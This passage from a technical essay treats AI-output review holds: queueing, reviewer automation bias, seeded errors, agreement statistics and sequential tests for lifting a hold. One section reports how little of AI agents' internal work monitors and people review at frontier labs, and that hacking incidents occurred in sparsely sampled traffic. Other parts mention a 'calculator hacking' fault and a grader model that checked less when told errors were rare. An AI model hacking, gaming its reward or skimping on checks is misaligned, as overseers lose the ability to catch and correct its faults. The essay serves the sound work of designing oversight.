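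Before relying on a routing rule, the insurer should run it on a day's stored summaries and count how many it flags, then repeat the count after every repair. If the count falls from 820 to 18 after a repair that changes the instructions, the repair may have changed the scores without fixing the errors.

### Errors that come back as work

The estimate of 34 reviewers covers only the time to judge each summary. Missed errors lead to complaints and appeals, which the same reviewers may have to handle. If reviewers catch half of the serious errors, 60 wrong summaries still go out each day. If each takes five hours to correct, that adds 300 hours of work a day, enough for another 37 or 38 full-time people.

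Bartolucci and Vivo built this effect into their model. When a person reviews an AI draft, the human time spent on the task is

*T* = *r* + *M* × *R*,

where *r* is the time for review, *M* is 1 if an error escapes and 0 if none does, and *R* is the time needed to repair the damage. Most tasks are quick and a few take very long. The average may be lower than for work done by hand, but the variation is much greater, and variation lengthens the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo call the gap between faster tasks and longer waits the "variance wedge".

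The insurer's figures can illustrate this. Suppose one employee handles a small class of claims. Writing a summary by hand always takes 30 minutes. Reviewing an AI draft takes 8 minutes, but 3% of the drafts have an error that the reviewer misses and that later takes up five hours.

| | Average work per claim | Wait with 8 claims a day | Wait with 15 claims a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 225 minutes |
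| AI draft with review | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 97 minutes |

With eight claims a day, the AI drafts nearly halve the work but more than double the wait. With 15 a day, writing by hand keeps the employee busy 94% of the time, so saving work matters more than avoiding variation, and the AI drafts cut the wait by more than half.

Writing summaries for 20 claims a day by hand would take 600 minutes, but the working day has 480. Each AI draft saves 13 minutes on average, so the employee can keep up only by using AI drafts for at least 46% of the claims. If reviewing and repairing a draft took longer than writing the summary by hand, using AI drafts would not help. An organisation choosing between a release-after-review hold and human work as the fallback should compare the time needed to review and repair outputs with the time needed to do the work by hand.

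The model is simplified in that the whole team counts as one server, tasks go to AI or to people without being inspected first, and the same team repairs the errors. If another department handles complaints, the review queue is shorter but the total work does not shrink.

The model also implies that busy reviewers will check fewer drafts, because each minute spent on one delays every task behind it. In a release-after-review hold, that would let more errors through on the busiest days. The insurer can guard against this by setting a minimum check for every summary in advance and sending any summaries beyond the reviewers' capacity to the fallback.

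### Deciding what joins the queue

Social media companies have long had more posts than their reviewers can read. Their software typically scores each post for harm and uses fixed thresholds to remove the clearly harmful ones, keep the clearly harmless ones, and send the rest to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, argue that fixed thresholds are inefficient because the number of posts and the number of available reviewers change during the day. The same thresholds can send reviewers too many posts at one hour and leave them idle at another.

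When a post arrives, the rule compares the harm expected from leaving it unreviewed with the delay that reviewing it would cause for other posts. The expected harm is the total that the software's own decision is likely to cause while the post stays relevant. The rule estimates the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. The post joins the queue if the expected harm, multiplied by a weight, is greater than the delay, so a post has to be riskier to get in as the queue grows.

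Lykouris and Weng compared the rule's loss with that of a benchmark that also has limited reviewers. They proved that, for a fixed number of post types, the rule's extra loss grows at most with the square root of the longest time a post stays relevant. If software alone or people alone make the decisions, the extra loss can grow in direct proportion to that time. When posts stay relevant 100 times longer, it can therefore grow about tenfold under the rule and a hundredfold without it. They also proved that no fixed procedure can improve on square-root growth.

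These guarantees assume that a reviewer always discovers how harmful a post is. Real reviewers miss some harm, so adding a post to the queue helps less than the model predicts.

The rule needs one change before an insurer can use it in a release-after-review hold. On a social network, the software's decision stands for any post that nobody reviews. In a hold, a claim that nobody reviews goes to the fallback, so the harm from leaving it out is whatever harm the fallback would do. A complicated injury claim that the previous version often gets wrong should therefore join the queue even on a busy day, while a claim for a broken windscreen, which the previous version handles well, should join only when reviewers have time.

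*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) aims to **limit the total load** on patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Anyone can submit to these institutions, and AI makes submitting easy. In December 2025, Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

Naito starts from the requirement that the number of submissions, multiplied by the reviewer time each one takes, must not exceed the time available. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by

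ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years.

Slowing the growth helps more, because halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. Naito therefore proposes estimating each submission's load from things software can count, such as pages and citations, and capping the total load that enters review. Submissions above the cap would take a slower path, such as a waiting period tied to the submitter's identity. The software does not judge content, so it adds no judgements for people to check.

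In Naito's simulations, this design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with adding capacity alone. The result depends on assumed parameter ranges, and the advantage disappeared in most simulations if the effect on the load faded within about six years.

Naito answers seven objections, some more convincingly than others. One objection is that more accurate AI will make review easier. Naito replies that it may also produce more outputs, each needing follow-up work, and this seems right. Another is that institutions can hire more reviewers. Naito replies that hiring at best adds capacity at a steady pace while the load compounds, but the paper's own analysis shows that reviewers can keep up if their capacity compounds just as fast.

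Naito argues that if AI checked AI, somebody would have to verify the checker. That is true, but people can estimate the checker's error rate from a random sample without reading everything it approved. Naito also argues that weak oversight isn't acceptable just because AI makes fewer errors than people, since the absolute number of serious failures matters and can rise when volume grows faster than accuracy. During a hold, the fallback's error rate matters too, because withholding a system that makes fewer errors than its fallback would harm consumers.

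The other objections concern fairness and openness. Naito argues that nobody could verify disclosures of AI use at scale, that the right to submit doesn't include immediate review, and that wealthy submitters who pay for extra capacity are using the system as intended.

Yearly growth hardly matters for the insurer, because its claims depend on the number of policies and accidents, and a hold should last weeks. Measuring load by pages is still a good idea. Ten reviewers who can judge 600 ordinary claims a day might manage only 200 with long medical files, so a cap on the number of claims would not protect them from overload.

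### Services too large to read

AI agents can produce far more than people can read. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical staff half their working week.

People review a tiny share of AI outputs for safety. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), which collects figures the companies have published, reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of internal agents' work each week, and people review about 50. The figure of 50 comes from the company's August 2026 risk report, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) gives the same number.

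Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports that one to two transcripts in every thousand are flagged. The figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read about one in every one to two million. They cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. At OpenAI, monitors escalated 0.001% to 0.01% of internal coding agents' work for review.

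Neither company was holding these agents, so their work took effect without waiting for review. The 50 transcripts are not a random sample, because software filters and summarises the flagged transcripts before people select any. Reading them may be a good way to find serious misconduct, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave.

A sudden fault would overwhelm this arrangement. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which would take reviewers 100 weeks at 50 a week. A company would surely assign more people in an emergency, but Pistillo and colleagues note that this might not be enough. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, also lists the saturation of human oversight as a risk when agents interact. An organisation can set a limit in advance, for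 instance by sending new work to the fallback whenever reviewers have been more than 90% busy for a whole day.

Monitors that read only a sample can also miss problems in the traffic they sample least. According to ai.rud.is, one of Anthropic's monitors read 25% of the high-impact actions taken through common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which agents used tools. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk from misaligned models all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, if a fault affects ten outputs, the sample has a 98% chance of missing all of them.

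A service that produces ten million outputs a day cannot put a release-after-review hold on all of them. At the insurer's pace of 60 outputs a day per reviewer, it would need about 167,000 reviewers. According to Lykouris and Weng, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers in 2023 for 60 billion posts a month, or one reviewer for every four million monthly posts.

A review-only hold is still possible, because reviewers need only a random sample. If the true error rate is 2%, a sample of 500 measures it to within about 1.2 percentage points, whether the service produces 2,000 outputs a day or ten million. Ten reviewers would be enough here, as they are for the insurer, as long as the fallback can handle all ten million requests.

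Random samples contain too few cases when a fault is rare. The "calculator hacking" that OpenAI found in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies would appear in a daily sample of 500 about once every six days. Reviewers would need 57 days to find ten cases, while a service of this size would produce about 3,500 cases a day. Engineers would have to search for such a fault with software, then have reviewers judge a sample of the replies it flags and a sample of those it lets through.

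A large service can also run a release-after-review hold on a narrow class of outputs. Ten reviewers can together read 500 outputs a day, which is 0.005% of ten million daily outputs. That might be enough to review every reply about doses of one dangerous drug, for example, if software can reliably recognise the questions.

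## Whether reviewers catch the faults

A hold works only if reviewers recognise bad outputs. Many organisations already rely on people to do this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people for evaluation.

Experimental results on how much reviewers catch vary widely. Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and the physicians who reviewed them missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If the insurer's reviewers did as badly as those physicians, 4% of the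 summaries they released would contain a serious error, twice what the bar allows.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes following wrong advice from missing a problem the machine did not flag. A claims reviewer might accept a wrong amount, or might not notice that the summary leaves out a second injury.

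Wrong AI suggestions can make reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

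Those radiologists had just watched the system get ten cases right, whereas reviewers in a hold know that the system has failed, and their suspicion probably helps. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves, with errors modelled on those of language models. Participants who viewed AI favourably missed more wrong figures than sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference.

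Half of the participants also had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This half rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, than the other half. The insurer could therefore let reviewers mark a summary as faulty and leave the correction to a colleague.

Who reviews also matters. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured automation bias at 9.0% in the general public and 3.9% among cadets at the US Military Academy. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, all four of which had experts doing tasks from their own work. Experienced claims handlers are therefore a better choice than temporary staff, although the mammogram study shows that experienced people can have the bias too.

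### When faults are rare

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average. As cancerous cells became more common, students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms.

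Adding people made this worse. At 10% prevalence, the majority view of seven students missed more cancerous cells than a single student did, because a majority improves on its members only if each is right more than half the time. If three people each recognise a cancerous cell with probability 0.489, the probability that at least two of them do is

0.489³ + 3 × 0.489² × 0.511 ≈ 0.484.

The students were judging images, and the effect may be larger or smaller for people reading text. If it occurs in a hold, it will make a repair look more successful than it is. Suppose 6% of summaries contain a serious error and reviewers catch 70% of these, so they mark 4.2% of summaries as faulty. A repair then halves the true rate to 3%. Because reviewers now see fewer errors, they catch only half of them and mark 1.5% of summaries as faulty. The system seems to meet the 2% bar when it doesn't.

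Reviewers miss fewer faults when they encounter more of them. Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and participants learned immediately whether they had judged those correctly. The rest needed labels, and 20% of the cells in them were cancerous. When 20% of the images with known answers showed cancerous cells, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. When the researchers raised the share among the known answers to 50%, individuals missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

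Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no helped too. With the 20% feedback, the pooled yes-or-no answers of nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Other participants gave probabilities, and the researchers used the images with known answers to correct for people's habit of guessing too low. The pooled answers then missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3% of the others. The insurer's reviewers could likewise enter the probability that a summary contains a serious error.

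### Fatigue

Psychologists have long known that people detect less the longer they keep watch. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for a similar effect in reviewers of AI-written code. The reviewers' approval rate followed a steady trend, which the paper interprets as a sign of habituation, but the language of their comments did not get worse.

Reviewers who speed up may be tired or may have learned the task. Participants in the study by Beck and colleagues spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the remaining seven. A participant's total time had almost no correlation with accuracy, though longer times were associated with fewer missed errors in a fuller statistical model. Ten tables are too few to show how a full day of reviewing affects reviewers.

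*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay constant, and for reviewers who disagree with the AI less and less. It also recommends working in shifts. During a hold, a drop in disagreement could mean either that reviewers are missing faults or that the system has been successfully repaired.

Seeded errors, known faults that the insurer places in the review queue, can settle the question because the repair doesn't change their number. But detecting a modest decline takes many of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 75% in the morning to 65% in the afternoon, the insurer would need about 330 seeded errors in each half of the day. A short hold won't allow for that many, so the insurer would do better to give reviewers regular breaks than to try to prove that they get tired.

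### Forming a judgement first

Reviewers are less likely to defer to a machine if they record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested experts who estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. The experts gave an estimate, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their answer. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to side with the AI. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38, so experts gave up a correct judgement for bad advice in about 7% of all assessments. The study did not compare them with experts who saw the advice straight away, so it does not show how much the first estimate helped. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier experiments in which deciding first did reduce over-reliance.

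A reviewer can open the claim's documents before reading the summary, note the amount, the date and the injuries, and then check the summary against these notes. This takes longer, so the insurer could try it on a fifth of the summaries and see whether the catch rate rises enough to justify the time.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that an AI's explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when they make an answer easy to verify. A link from each amount to the page it came from would probably help reviewers catch faults more than a paragraph of reasoning would.

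Hiding which version wrote a summary, as in the insurer's earlier paired comparison, also guards against reviewers judging the summary by its source. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) cites experiments in which evaluators preferred theses labelled as human-written to identical ones labelled as AI-written, even when the labels were false. A reviewer who knows a summary comes from the repaired version might be similarly lenient or harsh. When reviewers see both versions' summaries of a claim, the order should be random.

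*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists seven conditions for effective review, each with an indicator that an auditor can check. One condition is judgement before verdict. Another is vigilance, which is measured by the catch rate on seeded faults over time and by how often reviewers override the machine compared with its measured error rate. Reviewers who mark 0.5% of summaries when the system errs in 6% aren't really reviewing. Ghanem also wants reviewers to be independent of the team that builds or runs the system. Engineers who wrote a repair have an interest in seeing it pass.

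### Two reviewers and how far they agree

Suppose two of the insurer's reviewers independently read the same 1,000 summaries.

| | Second reviewer marks faulty | Second reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer marks faulty** | 15 | 6 |
| **First reviewer approves** | 6 | 973 |

They agree on 98.8% of the summaries. That sounds impressive, but two people who each marked 2.1% of summaries at random would agree on 95.9%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieve:

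κ = (0.988 − 0.959) / (1 − 0.959) ≈ 0.71.

If both reviewers approved every summary, their raw agreement would be 100%, but kappa would be undefined because chance alone would produce the same agreement. Jarmak uses this case to warn against relying on raw agreement.

A low kappa often means that people understand "serious error" differently. Jarmak recommends that experts label the same sample, discuss their disagreements, rewrite the definitions and try again on new cases. Cemri and colleagues did this with six annotators until kappa reached 0.88. Written definitions can raise agreement substantially. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had language models grade the importance of medical facts. Kappa was 0.177 for two models without a written standard and 0.662 for two with one, though the pairs also used different models and facts, which may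 explain part of the gain.

Even a high kappa doesn't mean the reviewers are right, since both may miss the same errors. The number of errors they both found can be used to make a rough estimate of how many they both missed. The second reviewer found 15 of the first reviewer's 21 errors, or 71%. If the second reviewer catches 71% of all errors, the 1,000 summaries contain about 21 / 0.71 ≈ 29 errors. Together the reviewers found 27, so both missed about two. The true number will be higher if some errors are hard for everyone to catch.

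Having two reviewers read every summary doubles the work, but here it would raise the catch rate from about 71% to 92%. The gain depends on sending a third person every summary that either reviewer marks. A rule that both must agree would miss 12 of the 27 errors.

### Correcting for what reviewers miss

Suppose the insurer seeds 100 errors over a week, 20 a day among the 500 summaries in its daily sample. Reviewers know that seeded errors exist but not where they are. If they catch 70, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 78%.

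Leaving the seeded summaries out of the count, reviewers mark 2% of the week's summaries as faulty. If they catch only 70% of serious errors, the true rate is

2% / 0.70 ≈ 2.9%.

The system appears to be exactly at the 2% bar, but it makes about 57 serious errors a day, and the bar allows 40. The two ends of the interval for the catch rate give a true rate of serious errors between 2.6% and 3.3%. The range is wider still when it accounts for chance in which summaries the reviewers read.

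This calculation assumes that reviewers never mark a sound summary as faulty. If they do, some of the marks are false alarms. Let θ be the true error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of sound summaries that reviewers wrongly mark. The share they mark in total is

*p* = *c* × θ + *f* × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes in the same form:

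θ = (*p* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the insurer's result changes to (2% − 1%) / (70% − 1%) ≈ 1.4%, and the system passes. The system goes from failing to passing at a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%. When errors are rare, sound summaries far outnumber faulty ones, so even with a tiny false-alarm rate, a large share of the marks are false alarms.

Measuring such a small false-alarm rate directly takes a lot of work. If reviewers raised no false alarms on 100 summaries known to be sound, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Having a specialist re-read every summary that reviewers mark, about 50 a week, is easier. If this removes nearly all the false alarms, the insurer can go back to dividing by the catch rate, provided it counts a seeded error as caught only when the specialist also confirms it.

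The estimator becomes unstable when reviewers mark faulty summaries only slightly more often than sound ones, because the denominator is then close to zero. It also needs enough known cases. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the false-alarm rate for one film catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The catch rate can change too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one calibration for several models assumes the judge behaves the same with each. Since people catch a smaller share of faults when faults are rare, the insurer should measure the catch rate again after every repair. It should also keep seeding errors at the same rate, because they may be keeping reviewers alert.

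### Seeded errors that are too easy or too hard

The correction is accurate only if reviewers catch seeded errors about as often as real ones. In the study by Beck and colleagues, participants corrected 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Suppose the insurer's reviewers have the same catch rates and mark 2% of summaries. If the insurer seeds swapped digits, it will estimate a true error rate of 2.4%. But if the system's real errors are misreadings of policy rules, the true rate is about 6.5%. Seeding more swapped digits would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the true rate.

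Seeded errors can also be too easy because they fall in easy claims. Suppose half of the claims are simple and half are complicated. The system errs in 2% of the simple ones and 10% of the complicated ones, and reviewers miss 10% and 50% of the errors respectively. With seeded errors spread evenly, reviewers miss 30%. But most of the system's own errors are in complicated claims, and reviewers miss

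(2% × 10% + 10% × 50%) / (2% + 10%) ≈ 43%

of them. Ghanem proposes dividing the miss rate on a system's own faults by the miss rate on faults seeded independently. Here the ratio is 43 / 30, or about 1.4. A ratio of 1 would mean that the seeded faults give a fair picture.

Seeded errors are sometimes harder to catch than real ones. The system may make the same mistake repeatedly, such as always confusing the repair cost with the payout, and reviewers learn the pattern after a few days, while a seeded error is a single change in an otherwise sound text. Staff who want to challenge the reviewers may also choose errors subtler than any the system makes.

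Errors of omission are especially hard to plant. Fox and colleagues tried to remove facts completely from clinical notes, and 44% of their attempts failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. They also checked 98 notes written by clinicians, which researchers often treat as correct, and found that every one differed materially from the conversation it recorded. The insurer therefore has to check a "clean" summary carefully before planting an error in it.

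Real errors from the past make better seeds. The insurer has about 300 from the first days of the faulty update, and it found them because the two versions disagreed. They are not skewed toward errors that reviewers notice easily, as a set of past complaints would be. But they leave out mistakes that both versions make, and a repaired version may fail in new ways.

### Models as first readers

A language model can read every summary and flag suspicious ones for people, but it needs calibration first. Jarmak recommends having experts label a set of cases that is not used to develop the grader and that contains enough rare faults to measure how often the grader catches them. Panthi and Abdelfattah, whose work Jarmak describes, had people label 115 disputed cases and found that each model agreed with the human labels at a kappa between 0.77 and 0.87. Only after this check did five models vote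 on all 1,902 disputed cases, so people labeled only 6% of them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to such graders.

Suppose a grader flags 80% of the insurer's faulty summaries and 15% of its sound ones. At the 6% error rate, it flags 378 summaries a day, 96 of them faulty. A random sample of 600 would contain only about 36 faulty summaries. As with any risk-based sample, reviewers must also read some of the unflagged summaries, because the grader misses 24 faulty ones a day.

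In a release-after-review hold, the grader is more useful for choosing what to release. The 1,622 unflagged summaries have an error rate of about 1.5%. If reviewers read 600 of these and catch 70% of the errors, about 0.4% of the released summaries are faulty, compared with 1.8% if they read 600 chosen at random from all the summaries. A person still approves every summary released. The benefit shrinks if reviewers overlook the same errors as the grader.

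Graders have particular trouble noticing missing information. Fox and colleagues tested whether eight grader designs scored a flawed clinical note below a sound copy. Guessing would succeed half the time. The designs succeeded in 79% to 94% of cases when the note contained added or altered facts, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people may catch omissions that graders miss. Graders improved when Fox and colleagues had them list the facts in the conversation and then look for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound notes.

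Graders may also check less carefully when they expect few errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI drafts and was told that checking every line would take 27 minutes and missing an error would waste ten hours. Full checking was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty (27 / 600 minutes), and the model checked more as the stated error rate rose. The insurer should tell its grader to check every fact, and not let it decide whether checking is worth the time.

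A grader related to the held system may share its faults. If both learned from similar data, they may misread the same things in the same way. Ghanem cites Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models favoured their own writing, and Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A different supplier's model may still have learned from much of the same data, so Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio of miss rates for each pair of models. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, however, a grader seemed slightly stricter with a model from its own supplier, though the comparison involved only 14 items.

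Different graders catch different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst 30, but together the systems found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would also increase as the insurer added graders.

A calibration for one kind of claim may not hold for another. In the study of recommenders, the grader was wrong on 2.3% of items from a film catalogue and 21.8% of items from Amazon. The insurer should calibrate separately for injury claims and windscreen claims, and recalibrate whenever the grader or the held system changes.

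### Is human review too weak to rely on?

One reason to doubt human review is that the physicians missed two thirds of faulty drafts and the students missed half of the cancerous cells. Review may also get harder as systems improve. Naito argues that checking highly accurate output can cost more than checking poor output, and cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can introduce new errors and create an illusion of control.

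An organisation can still measure how weak its reviewers are and allow for it. Suppose the insurer's reviewers catch only 33 of 100 seeded errors and mark 2% of summaries as faulty. The interval for their catch rate is about 25% to 43%, so the true error rate is between about 4.7% and 8.1%. The estimate is imprecise, but it clearly shows that the system fails its bar. In a review-only hold, the insurer can narrow the range by seeding more errors and reviewing a larger sample, but it can't correct for a kind of fault that nobody thought to seed.

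The reply is much weaker when the hold releases outputs after review. The correction estimates how many errors reviewers missed but doesn't identify them, so claimants still receive those errors. If seeded errors show that reviewers catch less than two thirds of errors, and the system errs in 6% of summaries, the insurer should stop releasing reviewed summaries and use the fallback until either the reviewers or the system improves.

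## Deciding that the bar has been restored

The insurer can estimate the held version's error rate from the reviewers' marks, corrected for the errors reviewers miss. To lift the hold, it also needs a rule for how low that estimate must be and how many summaries it must be based on. The insurer should write this rule into the exit criteria before seeing any results from a repaired version.

### Writing the bar

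The criterion "at most 2% of outputs with a serious error" is too vague to use. People who want the hold to end can still argue about which errors are serious, which requests count, what period the rate covers, and which users it applies to.

Factories settle the first of these by sorting defects into classes. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* distinguishes critical defects, which could endanger people, from major ones, which are likely to cause failure or make a product much less usable, and minor ones. For the insurer, leaving out a claimant's need for urgent treatment might be critical, a wrong amount major, and a misspelt street name minor. Each class needs its own limit. The insurer may want no critical errors, but no sample can prove there are none. If reviewers find none in 2,500 summaries, the true rate could still be 0.12%, or about two a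 day.

An overall error rate can also hide a high rate in one group. Suppose 30 of the 400 daily injury summaries contain a serious error, as do 10 of the other 1,600. The total of 40 meets the bar, although 7.5% of the injury summaries are faulty. A separate limit for injury claims, say 4%, would prevent this. But each extra limit makes it harder for a good version to pass. A version with a 79% chance of passing each of four independent tests has only a 39% chance of passing all four. The insurer should therefore set separate limits only for groups where errors do particular harm.

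The sample has to cover every kind of request the system will serve after the hold. If privacy rules bar reviewers from seeing claims with medical attachments, the insurer has no evidence about how the system handles those claims and should leave them with the fallback.

### A fixed error rate or the old version's rate

The insurer could require the repaired version to make serious errors in less than 2% of summaries, or to be as good as the previous version. If claims become harder and both versions make serious errors in 3% of summaries, the repaired version meets the second requirement but fails the first. The insurer can use the comparison to decide which version to run, and the fixed rate to judge whether claimants are getting acceptable service.

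McNemar's test showed that the faulty update was worse than the previous version, but finding no significant difference after a repair wouldn't show that the repaired version is as good as the previous one. With a small enough sample, the test would find no significant difference between almost any two versions. The insurer has to name a margin, the largest increase in errors it would tolerate, and show that the true increase is smaller.

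The narrower the margin, the more summaries reviewers have to read. Suppose both versions err in 1.6% of summaries, and half of each version's errors are on claims the other also gets wrong. To have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the repaired version is less than 0.4 percentage points worse, reviewers must judge both summaries of about 6,200 claims. That would take ten reviewers four weeks. With a margin of one percentage point, they would need to judge only about 990 claims, which would take less than four days.

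Checking the held version against a fixed bar requires only that version's summaries. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a method for certifying language models that treats this check as a statistical test. The test starts from the assumption that the model's true failure rate is above the threshold, and it limits the chance of certifying the model when that is true, even if the judge of each output makes mistakes.

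### An error-free run

The simplest test asks for a run of outputs without a serious error. If the true rate is 2%, each randomly chosen summary has a 98% chance of being sound, so the chance that *n* of them are all sound is 0.98ⁿ. The insurer wants this chance to be at most 5%:

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3.

Showing with 95% confidence that the rate of serious errors is below 2% therefore takes 149 summaries without one. This assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch 70%, a version with a 2% rate has a 12% chance of passing, and reaching 95% confidence takes 213 summaries.

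Requiring 149 summaries without an error is a quick test, but it often rejects good versions. A version with a true error rate of 1%, half of what the bar allows, would pass only 0.99¹⁴⁹ ≈ 22% of the time.

Larger samples can allow some errors and still limit false passes. The insurer chooses a sample size, then finds the highest error limit that a version with a 2% error rate would have at most a 5% chance of meeting. The table assumes that reviewers make no mistakes and that the insurer runs only one test.

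| Plan | Passes if the true rate is 2% | 1.6% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 summaries, no errors | 5% | 9% | 22% | 47% |
| 1,000 summaries, at most 12 errors | 4% | 19% | 79% | over 99% |
| 2,500 summaries, at most 38 errors | 5% | 41% | 99% | over 99% |

At 500 summaries a day, the largest plan takes a working week. Even under that plan, a version that matches the previous one's 1.6% error rate fails more often than it passes. The previous version was never tested this way. If the insurer would be satisfied with that version's quality, it should either collect far more evidence or accept a higher risk of a false pass.

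### Looking at the results every day

The 5% in the table holds only if the insurer checks the results once, at the planned sample size. In practice, people check every day and are tempted to stop on a day when the results look good.

Waiting for an error-free run shows how much this matters. Suppose reviewers keep reading and start the count again after each error. The average number of summaries they read before completing a run of *i* sound ones, when a share *p* is faulty, is

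*u* = (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁱ) / (*p* × (1 − *p*)ⁱ).

For a version exactly at 2% and a run of 149, *u* is about 965, or two days' sample. It has a 37% chance of completing the run on the first day and a 94% chance within five days. Even a version at 3% has a 55% chance within five days. Requiring 149 in a row at any point is therefore a far weaker test than requiring the first 149.

Sequential tests let reviewers check the results continuously as they come in. One such test keeps a running score that starts at 1 and compares a true serious-error rate of 1% with a rate of 2%. A sound summary is slightly more likely at 1%, so it multiplies the score by 0.99 / 0.98 ≈ 1.0102. A serious error is half as likely at 1%, so it multiplies the score by 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5. The version passes when the score reaches 20.

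If the true rate is 2%, the score's expected value after the next summary is the same as its current value, and at higher rates the score tends to fall. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however often anyone checks it. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) uses the same threshold of 20 to audit whether AI services deliver the reasoning effort that customers pay for.

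Reviewers can apply the test by counting. A version passes after 296 sound summaries if it makes no serious errors, and each serious error adds about 68 to the number of sound summaries required. A version with a serious error rate of 1% needs about 960 summaries on average to pass. A version with a rate of 1.6% has about a 40% chance of ever passing, because errors lower its score faster than sound summaries raise it.

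This test works best if the repaired version's true rate is near the 1% that the insurer guessed in advance. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, use a formula that needs no guess. It combines the evidence over all possible error rates and gives an upper limit on the true rate that is valid at every moment. With no errors in *t* summaries, the limit falls below 2% once

1 / ((*t* + 1) × 0.98ᵗ) ≥ 20,

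which happens at 451 summaries. The insurer pays for the flexibility with a longer run. A related method, in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), lets several AI judges read everything and chooses which outputs people should also label, while keeping the estimate valid whenever the reading stops.

### Minimum duration

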